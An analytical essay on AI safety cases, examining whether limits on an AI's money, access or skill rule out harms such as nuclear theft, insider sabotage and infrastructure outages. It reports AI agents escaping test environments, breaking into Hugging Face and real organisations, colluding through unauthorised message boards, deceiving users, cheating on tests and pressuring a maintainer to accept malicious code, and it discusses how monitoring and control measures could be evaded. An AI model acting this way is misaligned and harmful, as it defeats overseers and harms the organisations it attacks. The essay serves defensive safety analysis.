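Governments and companies can also restrict access to materials that are not naturally scarce. Laboratories commonly order custom-made DNA from companies, which can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Karnofsky gives DNA synthesis as an example of something society could restrict to contain the biological risk.

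A White House framework of April 2024 required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework. Such a rule does not apply to buyers who use private money, and it has limited force over suppliers abroad. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, and a policy that covers only orders would not cover DNA made this way.

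The gaps in DNA screening are matters of policy, and legislators could close many of them without any advance in AI safety. Until they do, a developer can't cite DNA screening as a single barrier. In the safety case, the developer has to specify which suppliers screen, in which countries, and whether someone could cause the harm without using any of those suppliers.

### What a limit on money covers

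A system that can't raise much money can't make large purchases or hire many people. With only $20,000, for example, it couldn't match either of two reported offers for nuclear material. Bunn and Wier describe a Russian businessman who offered $750,000 for stolen weapon-grade plutonium. Popular Science's *Can Terrorists Build the Bomb?* (2005) repeats the allegation that Osama bin Laden tried to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million and apparently fell for a scam, although Mueller cites testimony that the episode never happened.

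The published accounts don't show that either offer produced any bomb material. A rich buyer still needs a genuine seller, so the buyers may have been limited by access rather than money.

Someone without much money may still get what they need through theft, deception or willing help. The 1992 thief stole his uranium. Someone who never intends to pay can promise $1 million as easily as $1,000. Some insiders will help for reasons other than money. Bunn and Wier think both profit and religious conviction motivated the Pakistanis who leaked centrifuge technology and weapon blueprints.

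Mueller's best argument is that a nuclear plot needs many people, any of whom could talk, back out or make a serious mistake. This is a major source of protection even when the helpers are unpaid. If, for illustration, a plot needs 20 accomplices and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of staying loyal and doing the job properly, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. An AI that took over enough of the planning and design to reduce the number to eight would raise that chance to about 66 per cent without having to acquire any money.

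### Robots and remotely directed people

A person who takes instructions over the phone can do physical work for an AI, but may lack the necessary access or skill. A volunteer has no special right to enter a uranium store and may fail at the work, as most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study did. The most useful accomplice already works at the site and knows how to handle its materials. Few people fit this description, and their employers have usually vetted them.

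A robot has similar limits. It could do manual work for a system that has no human helpers, but it would have to get past the same guards and would attract more attention than an employee. Cheaper and more dexterous robots therefore matter most where the only barrier is the system's inability to do manual work, for example in an unguarded workshop. They would do less to weaken control over fissile material.

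Physical barriers do not fully protect a guarded site if software directs the machines that move or process a material, because whoever controls the software can act there without entering. A laboratory that runs experiments on remote instructions has the same weakness.

### Guards, inventories and inspectors

For harms in this class, most of the safety case has to describe who guards the material, whether anyone would notice a loss, and which suppliers check their customers. Capability tests of the model don't measure any of these. The protection can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Bunn and Wier report that employees at nuclear sites propped security doors open for convenience, and that guards patrolled with unloaded guns to avoid accidents.

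International checks can lapse as well. In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had done no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr nuclear plant in June. The Portuguese-language news report *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026) quotes him as seriously concerned about the lack of information on nuclear material Iran had previously declared. He called for a return to diplomacy to resolve the problem.

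A safety case that relied on those inspections would have weakened during 2026 even if the AI model had not changed. A developer that reviewed its safety case only when it released a new model could miss the weakening.

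## Which harms are limited by a privileged position that a deployed AI may already hold?

Guards and inventories protect mainly against outsiders. An employee with a pass and a password is already past much of that protection. Companies and governments now give AI agents the accounts and permissions they need for their work, and some harms require little more than that access.

These harms are the hardest for an acquisition-based claim to exclude. The claim concerns what a system can get, but a privileged position usually comes from whoever deploys the system, so it belongs to the endowment. In the earlier notation, the system's starting bundle, call it e, is always one of the bundles it can reach. If, for even one route r,

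e covers q(r),

then the harm is feasible on the first day, as the inside route to the outage was for an AI that already worked as an administrator.

A system trying to acquire an input has to do something that other people can notice or refuse, such as applying for a bank account, but it may be granted inputs just for doing its job well. A company that finds an agent useful will tend to trust it with more, so the agent can end up with many more inputs without trying to acquire any. A safety case that lists an agent's permissions on the day of release may therefore be out of date a few months later.

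### Access, authority and knowledge

The nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 guide for governments and plant operators, defines an insider as someone with authorised access to nuclear material, facilities or sensitive information who could commit or assist a malicious act. Every insider has at least one of three advantages over an outsider. The guide covers only people, but the advantages carry over easily to an AI agent that writes a company's software:

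| Attribute | Insider at a nuclear site | AI agent that writes software |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can enter areas, handle equipment and material, or use computer systems, including remotely | Can log in to code stores, servers and internal documents |
| Authority | May carry out operations and sometimes direct other staff | May change code, start computing jobs or instruct other agents |
| Knowledge | Knows the site, its procedures and sometimes its protection systems | Knows the code and how the company works |

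The comparison with an insider holds up well because the IAEA counts remote computer access, so an insider need never visit the site. A privileged position consists of access and authority on a computer system. Knowledge in this sense is more local than the expertise a model gets from training, and an agent acquires it by reading the material it works on.

A single attribute of a privileged position, such as authority, can be enough to cause harm. The IAEA gives the example of a manager at headquarters who rarely enters the plant but can issue a counterfeit order for delivery to an outside location. Staff who believe the order do the physical work. An AI agent with authority to place orders could get past some physical barriers in the same way, although it has no body.

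Insiders can also wait for the best moment, or spread a harmful act over a long period. The worker who stole 1.5 kilograms of uranium in small amounts committed what the IAEA calls a "protracted theft". Waiting costs an employee little because they draw a salary in the meantime, and it may cost an AI agent even less because the deployer pays for its compute.

The guide's assumption about deterrence applies less well to AI. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to give up if they are very likely to be identified. People have careers and freedom to lose, but nobody knows whether the risk of being identified would deter a misaligned AI, so a safety case shouldn't assume it would.

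### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI systems, made the comparison with human insiders explicit in June 2026. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue as follows:

1. Insider risk has two elements. Someone has authorised access, and that person takes actions that can damage national security, whether or not they intend to.
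2. AI models increasingly have authorised access to classified documents, restricted networks and cleared staff.
3. In experiments, AI models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights and lied about what they had done.
4. The risk from such models is therefore "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff.
5. Most existing rules define an insider as a person, so programmes for managing insider risk may not cover AI models. The US government should extend them.

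The first step of the argument doesn't depend on whether a model really has goals, because the official definitions include unintentional harm. An agent that discloses a secret by mistake is also an insider risk.

The third step has the weakest evidence about how likely the harm is. Most of the examples come from artificial tests, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model that misbehaves in such a test may not do so in deployment. METR put little weight on such demonstrations in its own assessment of AI companies. But an acquisition-based claim already assumes that the system is misaligned, so it depends on whether the model has the access and is capable of the act. The argument is fairly convincing on both points.

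Human insiders make up their minds separately and copies of a model may not, so "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. Suppose an agency employs 1,000 people, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being disloyal. It should expect one disloyal employee, and it will almost never have 20. If the agency instead uses 1,000 copies of a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of being misaligned, the expected number of misaligned copies is still one. But there will probably be none, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 are misaligned.

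Mueller argues that plots with many accomplices tend to fail because somebody talks. That argument is much weaker if the accomplices are all copies of one model. But this assumes that misalignment would appear in every copy. If it appeared only in certain situations, the copies would behave less alike.

### An AI company's own research and code

The companies that build the most capable models also use them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper expects the most advanced systems to work first inside these companies, and possibly only there. AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a company gains a lot by automating their work, and it may gain more by keeping the system from competitors.

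Stix and colleagues point out that an internal system may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers use. In one of their main scenarios, a company unknowingly puts a scheming system to work on AI research, and the system gains access and resources through that work without anyone detecting or controlling it. The system doesn't need theft or fraud to get these resources, because the company has assigned them to the project it is working on.

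In 2025 this was largely a forecast, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew little about internal deployment. The practice is now much better documented. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months.

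In a February 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic warned that models that write large amounts of critical code for an AI developer or a government might use that access to manipulate decisions, or to insert security flaws and exploit them. Transformer describes less dramatic possibilities, such as a model altering a few experimental results, hiding inconvenient ones or steering researchers towards dead ends. The worst consequences would come later, if the developer trained and released a more dangerous model because it wrongly trusted this work.

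Hardly any of these harms require the AI to have money. Training a rival model costs billions of dollars, but a system that influences its developer's next model doesn't need that money, because the developer buys the chips, pays the staff and runs the training.

Skill may still be a limit. Developers have no dependable way to give a model exactly the goals they want, and an AI system trying to pass on its own goals would face the same problem and would also have to hide the attempt. Making a company's safety research less accurate is probably easier, because the AI only has to introduce errors that reviewers miss. Evidence about whether skill limits either harm has to come from tests of the model and of the company's review process.

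### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the best public evidence on how much agents could do from inside an AI company. For the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

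METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had released a new model. Periodic assessment is appropriate here because a company can expand an agent's permissions at any time.

The evidence consists of six key facts, which METR sorted under means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report March – June 2026* summarises what it found:

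- **Means** covers the harmful actions that agents could take. Agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. Where progress was cheap to check, they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.
- **Motive** covers whether agents might attempt such actions. When a task was hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish it, or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
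- **Opportunity** covers whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. Monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although its quality varied. The most advanced models also had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so METR thought that monitoring their reasoning was likely to work.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the *Frontier Risk Report* documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These included escapes from test environments and attempts to cover up what the agents had done. An agent that cheats to finish a task is untrustworthy, but its cheating isn't necessarily evidence that it is trying to take over anything.

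METR considered only small rogue deployments plausible. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The agents' jobs supplied most of what they would have needed for this. An agent working inside an AI company already runs on the company's hardware, has an account on its systems and can read at least some of its code. An outside system would have to rent or steal the hardware. At the prices given earlier, $20,000 would rent enough to run 100 copies of Qwen3.6-27B for four to eight days. A rogue deployment on the company's own machines would have no rental bill, and a large company might spend so much on compute that 100 extra agents would add little to the total.

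The position is also a weakness because the company can take it away. Agents with their own money could move to another hosting provider, but agents running on the company's machines depend on hardware that the company can switch off. This may be part of why METR thought that small deployments were plausible but robust ones were not. The obstacles it identified were investigation and shutdown, so estimating what the agents could earn would have been little help in predicting the result.

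The exercise had limits as a form of accountability. Companies could leave silently at any point before they approved non-public information for publication, and they could redact or anonymise what concerned them. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But it stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report.

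METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report seems to have appeared by early December. It published two related pieces in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up one company's research, which is a different question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

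Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. That number comes from interviews and informal polls, so it is probably a poor measure of output, but it suggests that they rely heavily on a model the public can't use. Human researchers remained in control of the process. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so others can't easily check the conclusions.

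The second piece, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concerns public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Both publications fit METR's expectation that rogue deployments would become more robust within months, but neither shows that this happened, because robustness also depends on how much the companies have improved their safeguards. The finding from early 2026 is therefore too old to support a claim about the agents that companies use now.

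### Government and military networks

Governments have also given AI models access to sensitive systems. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US Department of War now runs AI models on classified networks. Its platform GenAI.mil has over 1.3 million users, and staff can use it to create agents permitted to handle the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The National Security Agency reportedly uses AI models to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems. AI-based systems reportedly help identify and prioritise targets in live operations.

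The number of users is a better measure of how widespread the models are than of how much power they have. A model that advises a few officers on where to strike holds a more dangerous position than one that helps a million people write memos.

Of these harms, disclosure of secrets has the clearest precedents. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, gave counterintelligence information to a foreign state. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, sent classified reports to online news outlets. Neither had to buy the information or break in to get it. An AI model on a classified network would start with similar access, but it would still need a way to get the information out. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, and this physical barrier can still limit the harm. The model could instead give officials false or selective analysis, which would require only their trust.

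The largest potential harms come from the resources that a military already has. An AI system limited to $20,000 could not buy an air force, but a model that recommends targets influences how an air force is used. The military supplies the weapons, the crews and the legal authority. Harm then requires only that people act on a bad recommendation, or that an automated system acts on it without human approval.

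Human judgement is therefore the gate here. If an officer checks every target against independent evidence, the model can mislead the officer but can't carry out a strike itself. Causing 1,000 deaths, the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' sample objective, would probably take many bad recommendations before anyone noticed a pattern, or a single one about a crowded place. If officers have too little time to check, their judgement no longer acts as a gate, and the model doesn't have to acquire anything to cause the harm.

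### Administration of software and infrastructure

There is little public evidence about AI agents that administer widely used software or public infrastructure, so the best guide is what people have done in those jobs. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the City of San Francisco, had legitimate administrative access to its fibre-optic network. Pistillo and colleagues list him as an insider because he denied the city administrative control over parts of that network. His access came with his job, and he needed no money to misuse it.

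The case shows how much control one administrator can have, but losing control of part of one city's network is far from a catastrophe. An administrator could do much more harm by shutting down a system that hospitals or a power grid depend on. The amount of harm would depend on whether the operators had backups and manual controls, and on how quickly they could restore service. An AI with an administrator's position could start an outage, but it would need more than that position to make the outage last.

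A position at a software supplier can give access to far more systems, because customers install the supplier's updates on their own machines. The SolarWinds attackers reached their victims through such an update in 2020, but they first had to break into the company. An agent with permission to change and release the software would already have the access it needed.

The same case shows that getting in can cost less than the work that follows. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that what attackers did once inside cost $525,000 on average, or $16,500 when SolarWinds is left out. Even if that average covers only the five attacks in which this phase was a bottleneck, the phase must have cost more than $2.5 million in the SolarWinds attack. If nearly all of that paid for expert work at $2,000 a day, the work took about 1,250 days. At the invented price of $100 for a day of AI work, the compute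 would cost $125,000.

An AI with $20,000 of its own couldn't afford that, so a limit on resources can still rule out the most ambitious uses of a privileged position, unless the agent can run the work on its employer's compute. A safety case for an agent in this role therefore has to account for the employer's hardware the agent can use, as well as its permissions.

### Narrower permissions and faster detection

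The obvious reply is that a deployer can grant an AI agent only the permissions a task requires and watch what the agent does with them. The nuclear industry manages people in the same way. The IAEA recommends preventive measures such as vetting staff before they start and limiting their access, authority and knowledge afterwards. It combines these with protective measures to detect, delay and respond to a malicious act, so that an insider would have to overcome several layers of security. One such measure is the two-person rule, under which nobody performs a sensitive operation alone.

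Proposals for AI follow a similar pattern. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if a model evades both the tests and the monitoring. Stix and colleagues want companies to set tiered access to their internal systems and create dedicated bodies to oversee internal deployment.

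Some of these safeguards should work better on AI agents than on people. A company can put a model through thousands of staged temptations, record every step of its work, and suspend every copy of it at once, which an employer can't do with people. The two-person rule needs some adjustment, because a second copy of the same model is not as independent a check as a second person.

Detection helps most against harms that take many steps. Suppose the company has a 20 per cent chance of catching each harmful act in time, independently of the others. An agent that needs only one such act has an 80 per cent chance of completing it, while an agent that needs ten has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing them all. For a harm that takes a single irreversible act, withholding the permission or requiring a person's approval beforehand works better than detection.

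Such restrictions make an AI less useful to its deployer. An agent that has to wait for a person's approval saves less of that person's time, and a company whose staff feel 12 times as productive with a model will be reluctant to slow it down. The right balance depends on the permission. For example, an agent that can't delete backups is almost as useful as one that can, while reviewing every line of code an agent writes could cancel much of its benefit.

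The reply that reviewers would reject the bad code, or that an alarm would sound, is a good one, but it rests on safeguards. That makes it a control argument, in Clymer and colleagues' terms, and no longer an inability argument. An estimate of the agent's earning power is then not enough, and the developer has to show which permissions each agent holds, how often realistic tests of the safeguards succeed, and how quickly someone can intervene.

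A safeguards argument can still include a premise about what the model cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is a claim about inability. Others are that severe misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. None of the eight is about a shortage of money or compute.

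Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" in February. By August it had raised the rating to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the security implications of Anthropic's report.

A developer could remove a dangerous permission altogether, so that the system would have to acquire it, and then argue that the system would fail to do so. That argument would have to cover every way the system could get the permission back, including persuading a member of staff to restore it.

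## Can an AI turn one input into another?

If a developer takes a dangerous permission away from an AI agent, the harm becomes access-gated again, but only while the agent can't get the permission back. The agent might pay someone who has it, break into the system that grants it, or persuade a staff member to restore it. Each is a conversion, in which an actor uses one input to obtain another.

The test for a gate doesn't account for converting one input into another, so it shows what an actor lacks now but not how long the actor will lack it. Balesni and colleagues similarly warned that an autonomous system could gain missing affordances on its own. An access-gated harm stays out of reach of an AI with money or skill only if turning these into access is slow, expensive or likely to attract attention. The same is true of resource-gated and skill-gated harms when an AI has the other inputs.

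### Money into a position

In May 2025 Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange with more than 100 million customers, announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents, who then abused their access to customer support systems to steal account data (*Protecting Our Customers*, 2025).

The criminals had paid for a fairly junior level of access, which gave them no passwords, private keys or funds. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase suffers data breach, exposing customer information to hackers* (2025) reports that the theft affected fewer than 1 per cent of the customers who make transactions in a given month. The stolen records included names, addresses and images of identity documents.

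Even so, the position was valuable. Coinbase estimated that fixing the problems and reimbursing customers would cost $180 million to $400 million, according to Fortune (2025). According to a second Fortune article (2025), the data did not give access to Coinbase's cryptocurrency vaults but helped the criminals pose as its staff, and some customers sent them money. The criminals also demanded a $20 million ransom, which Coinbase refused to pay. They had used money to gain the position, the position to get information, and the information to seek more money.

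A support worker's access is easier to buy than most employees' because there are many support workers and the buyer needs only a few to agree. The buyer can also try several employers. Someone familiar with the incident told Fortune that the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully.

The buyer's main danger is that someone will report the offer. Suppose, for illustration, that each person approached has a 3 per cent chance of accepting and a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that somebody accepts before anybody reports is 3 / (3 + 5), or about 38 per cent. If employers could double the reporting rate, that chance would fall to 23 per cent. Staff who know how to report a bribe, and expect their employer to thank them for it, may therefore protect a position better than a limit on the AI's money would.

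The Coinbase criminals were people, so their success doesn't show that an AI could recruit insiders as well as they did. But an AI could make such offers online, so its lack of a body wouldn't necessarily stop it.

### Skill into money

In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. That is about twice the $700 million suggested earlier for a very cheap plutonium programme. Thieves may not be able to spend everything they steal, and North Korea has trained staff and little fear of prosecution. Still, the theft shows that skill can produce money on the scale a resource-gated harm requires.

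Cryptocurrency removes some of the obstacles an AI would face in using a bank account. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that a bank can identify its customers, halt a payment or freeze an account. Usually nobody can do these things on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency payments. The remaining controls are mostly at exchanges and other services that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, though some issuers of stablecoins, which track the value of a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze funds. Marino and Juels think users can often get around these controls.

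They go further and argue that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, because acquiring it is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources. This seems too strong, since an agent can have access to a wallet with no money in it. Some of their examples also suggest that agents are bad at keeping money. One agent sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip, and another lost $100,000 to an attacker who fed it malicious commands.

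Other examples are more worrying. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had started using the company's compute to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. An agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a little-known token and promoted the token until the holding was worth over $1 million on paper. Selling it might have raised much less, because a large sale can depress the price of such a token.

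Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically, may offer a more direct way of turning skill into money. Marino and Juels list exploiting their flaws among the strategies open to AI agents. Researchers can score models on smart contract tests in dollars, which is much closer to the measure needed for an acquisition-based claim than a percentage of tasks passed. But the dollar score would still overstate A(T) if the test used flaws that real owners had already fixed or ignored the difficulty of spending stolen money, and it would understate A(T) if a later model were better at finding flaws.

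Suppose an attempt at theft costs c in compute, succeeds with probability p and takes a sum v, of which the thief can spend a fraction k. The attempt pays for itself on average if

p × k × v > c.

If c is $100, p is 1 per cent, v is $50,000 and k is 40 per cent (all invented values), each $100 of compute returns $200 on average. But an AI that starts with $1,000 can make only ten attempts and has about a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. With $20,000, it can make 200 attempts and has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. Having too little money at the start can therefore prevent an AI from establishing a conversion that is profitable on average.

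Once the AI has enough to survive bad luck, the speed of the conversion matters a lot. If it doubles its money every month, it turns $20,000 into $1.28 million in six months, compared with $80,000 if each doubling takes three months. Both figures assume that it doesn't run out of targets and that nobody stops it, which becomes less likely as the thefts grow.

### Skill into access

Between April and July 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into computer systems without permission. All the incidents began during cybersecurity tests, in which developers and evaluators switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do.

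OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat on their test. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

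The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem with a test that it ran 122 times on seven models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents had from the start | Compute, software tools and shared login details, but no intended internet access | Compute, software tools and internet access left open by mistake | Compute, software tools and internet access granted on purpose |
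| What they spent | Compute, over about five days | Compute; one model also tried to obtain money and failed | Compute, over about three days |
| What they gained | The ability to run code on 41 production workers, production credentials and four private code repositories | Credentials, access to a database with several hundred rows of company data, and entry to systems at two other organisations | Some online accounts; the most serious attempts failed |
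| Who noticed | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI on 19 July | Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach | AISI's security team on 28 July |

The reports describe no purchases by the agents. A safety case that put these models' budget at zero dollars could have been correct about the budget and still have failed to account for the break-ins.

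In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 needed an online account, which seemed to require a paid service. It tried several ways of getting the money, failed at all of them, then found a free service that worked just as well. Someone who had tested only its ability to raise money would have seen it fail, but the model went on to plant a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems, and it got into a security company through one of them.

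The agents did have plenty of other inputs. According to OpenAI's technical report, some agents could use far more reasoning tokens than its products allow. AISI's and Anthropic's agents already had internet access. The incidents are therefore good evidence about what a well-supplied agent can convert into other inputs, but weaker evidence about an agent that would first have to rent its own hardware.

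Measuring a single agent's endowment can also understate what several agents could do together. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 OpenAI agents that helped each other through an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, of which 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant them to work separately. By sharing discoveries and pooling compute, they could do much more than any one of them alone. A developer that limits each agent to a small budget has to add up the budgets of all the agents that might cooperate.

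Gains can also pass from one run to the next. In AISI's test, an agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI took down the service behind an earlier message board on 5 July and rebuilt it, but agents were still able to get a new board and had one by 8 July.

Access was harder to get in some cases than in others. Anthropic's models used basic techniques on weak defences, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find previously unknown flaws. In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, but AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

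The incidents show that models available in July 2026 could get at least this far, but they don't give a success rate for an AI that is trying to gain access. Most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs gave the model no reason to attack anyone outside the test, so the figure of six doesn't measure how often it would succeed if it tried. AISI's 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't 19 independent attempts.

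Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Its newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software of its public product. Both findings are encouraging about what models will choose to do, but they can't support an acquisition-based claim, which assumes that the system is trying to cause harm.

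### Persuasion into money

The best evidence on whether persuasion can produce money comes from four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. The last experiment, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

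Each participant had a text conversation with either the AI or a canvasser, without being told which. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

| Conversation partner | Participants | Extra donation per person, compared with the control group | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
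| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, although the exact ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers is wide. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave did so in larger amounts.

This is still a very low return for an AI trying to make money. At 21.3p a conversation, raising £10,000 would take about 47,000 conversations with a median length of ten minutes. The experimenters had also recruited the participants, paid them to take part and given them the pound. A real fundraiser has to find people who will listen and who have money to spare. But the £1 bonus capped every gift. The canvassers' company had raised an average of £36.50 per donor in its earlier work for the charity, so a higher limit might have produced larger donations. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasion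 may work differently when the stakes are higher.

They also suggest barriers that could matter more than persuasiveness. An AI has to pass the identity checks on messaging services before it can talk to anyone, and people outside a paid study may not give it ten minutes.

### Persuasion into labour

Labour is harder to obtain than a small donation because it usually takes more than one decision. The donation study suggests that a single conversation wouldn't be enough to secure it. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they donated. In their experiments on political attitudes, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 over a median of ten months.

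An AI that wanted months of work from someone would therefore probably have to keep talking to them. This needn't be difficult, since it can hold many conversations at once, but each conversation gives the person another chance to become suspicious. Fading matters much less if the AI needs only a quick favour. An employee can restore a permission in a minute, for example, and may not regret it until the next day.

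The attitude experiments also suggest that limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages could make this conversion harder. The AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, even after they had trained against it, but it wrote messages of 294 words on average and answered in under a second. The debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the trained debaters disappeared.

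A messaging service could impose similar limits. They would make the AI less persuasive in each conversation, but it would still be as good as a trained debater and could talk to thousands of people at once. Limiting the number of accounts it can use would probably do more to reduce the total labour it could recruit.

### The outage example with conversions

In the earlier invented example, an AI needed $90,000 to cause an outage from outside, or $500 and an administrator's position to cause one from inside. It could raise only $20,000 and had no such position, so it seemed unable to use either route.

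Suppose an administrator would lend the AI an account for a bribe of $15,000. The inside route costs $15,000 + $500 = $15,500, which the AI can afford. The developer responds by tightening the AI's spending controls until it can raise only $10,000, which rules out the bribe. But the AI can also break in and steal an administrator's account, which requires 50 days of expert work. At $100 of compute a day, the intrusion costs $5,000 and the whole route costs $5,500, still within its budget.

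Cutting the limit again, to $5,000, would rule out the intrusion too. It wouldn't rule out an administrator who agrees to help for nothing.

| Most the AI can raise | Bribe, $15,500 | Intrusion, $5,500 | Unpaid insider, $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Affordable | Affordable | Affordable |
| $10,000 | Too expensive | Affordable | Affordable |
| $5,000 | Too expensive | Too expensive | Affordable |

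The cheapest route now costs $500 instead of $90,000, although the outage itself is no easier to cause. To rule out every route with a money limit alone, the developer would have to keep the AI's funds below $500, which might not be enough for it to do its job.

The intrusion might also fail. Suppose each attempt costs $5,000 and has a one in four chance of success, and that failures alert nobody. Within the $20,000 limit, the AI could pay for three attempts and the $500 needed for the outage, which gives it a 1 − 0.75³ = 58 per cent chance of success. With $10,000, it could pay for only one attempt and the outage, and its chance would be 25 per cent. Getting in costs $20,000 on average, so an analyst who compared the average total of $20,500 with the $20,000 limit would wrongly conclude that the AI couldn't afford the attack. A safety case should therefore estimate how likely the AI is to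 succeed within its budget instead of relying on the average cost.

If the first failure alerts someone, the extra money may be useless, because the AI would have a 25 per cent chance of success with either budget. Better monitoring would then protect the system more than halving the AI's funds would.

### Slow, visible or impossible conversions

An administrator's account is fairly easy to get. Someone defending an argument from limited resources could reply that the most dangerous inputs are much harder to get, and that we shouldn't assume all six can be exchanged for one another.

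The known smuggling cases suggest that an AI with $10 million might still find nobody who could supply enough fissile material for a weapon. More money would help only if the AI could use it to persuade someone with access to steal the material, which would take time and involve people who might reveal the plan.

Command authority is even harder to buy. A bribed officer can misuse their own authority but can't sell their rank, and their orders usually have to pass through other people who may question them. Earning the trust that command requires can take a human a whole career. The Coinbase case is a smaller example, since the criminals could buy access to customer records but didn't get the keys to the vaults.

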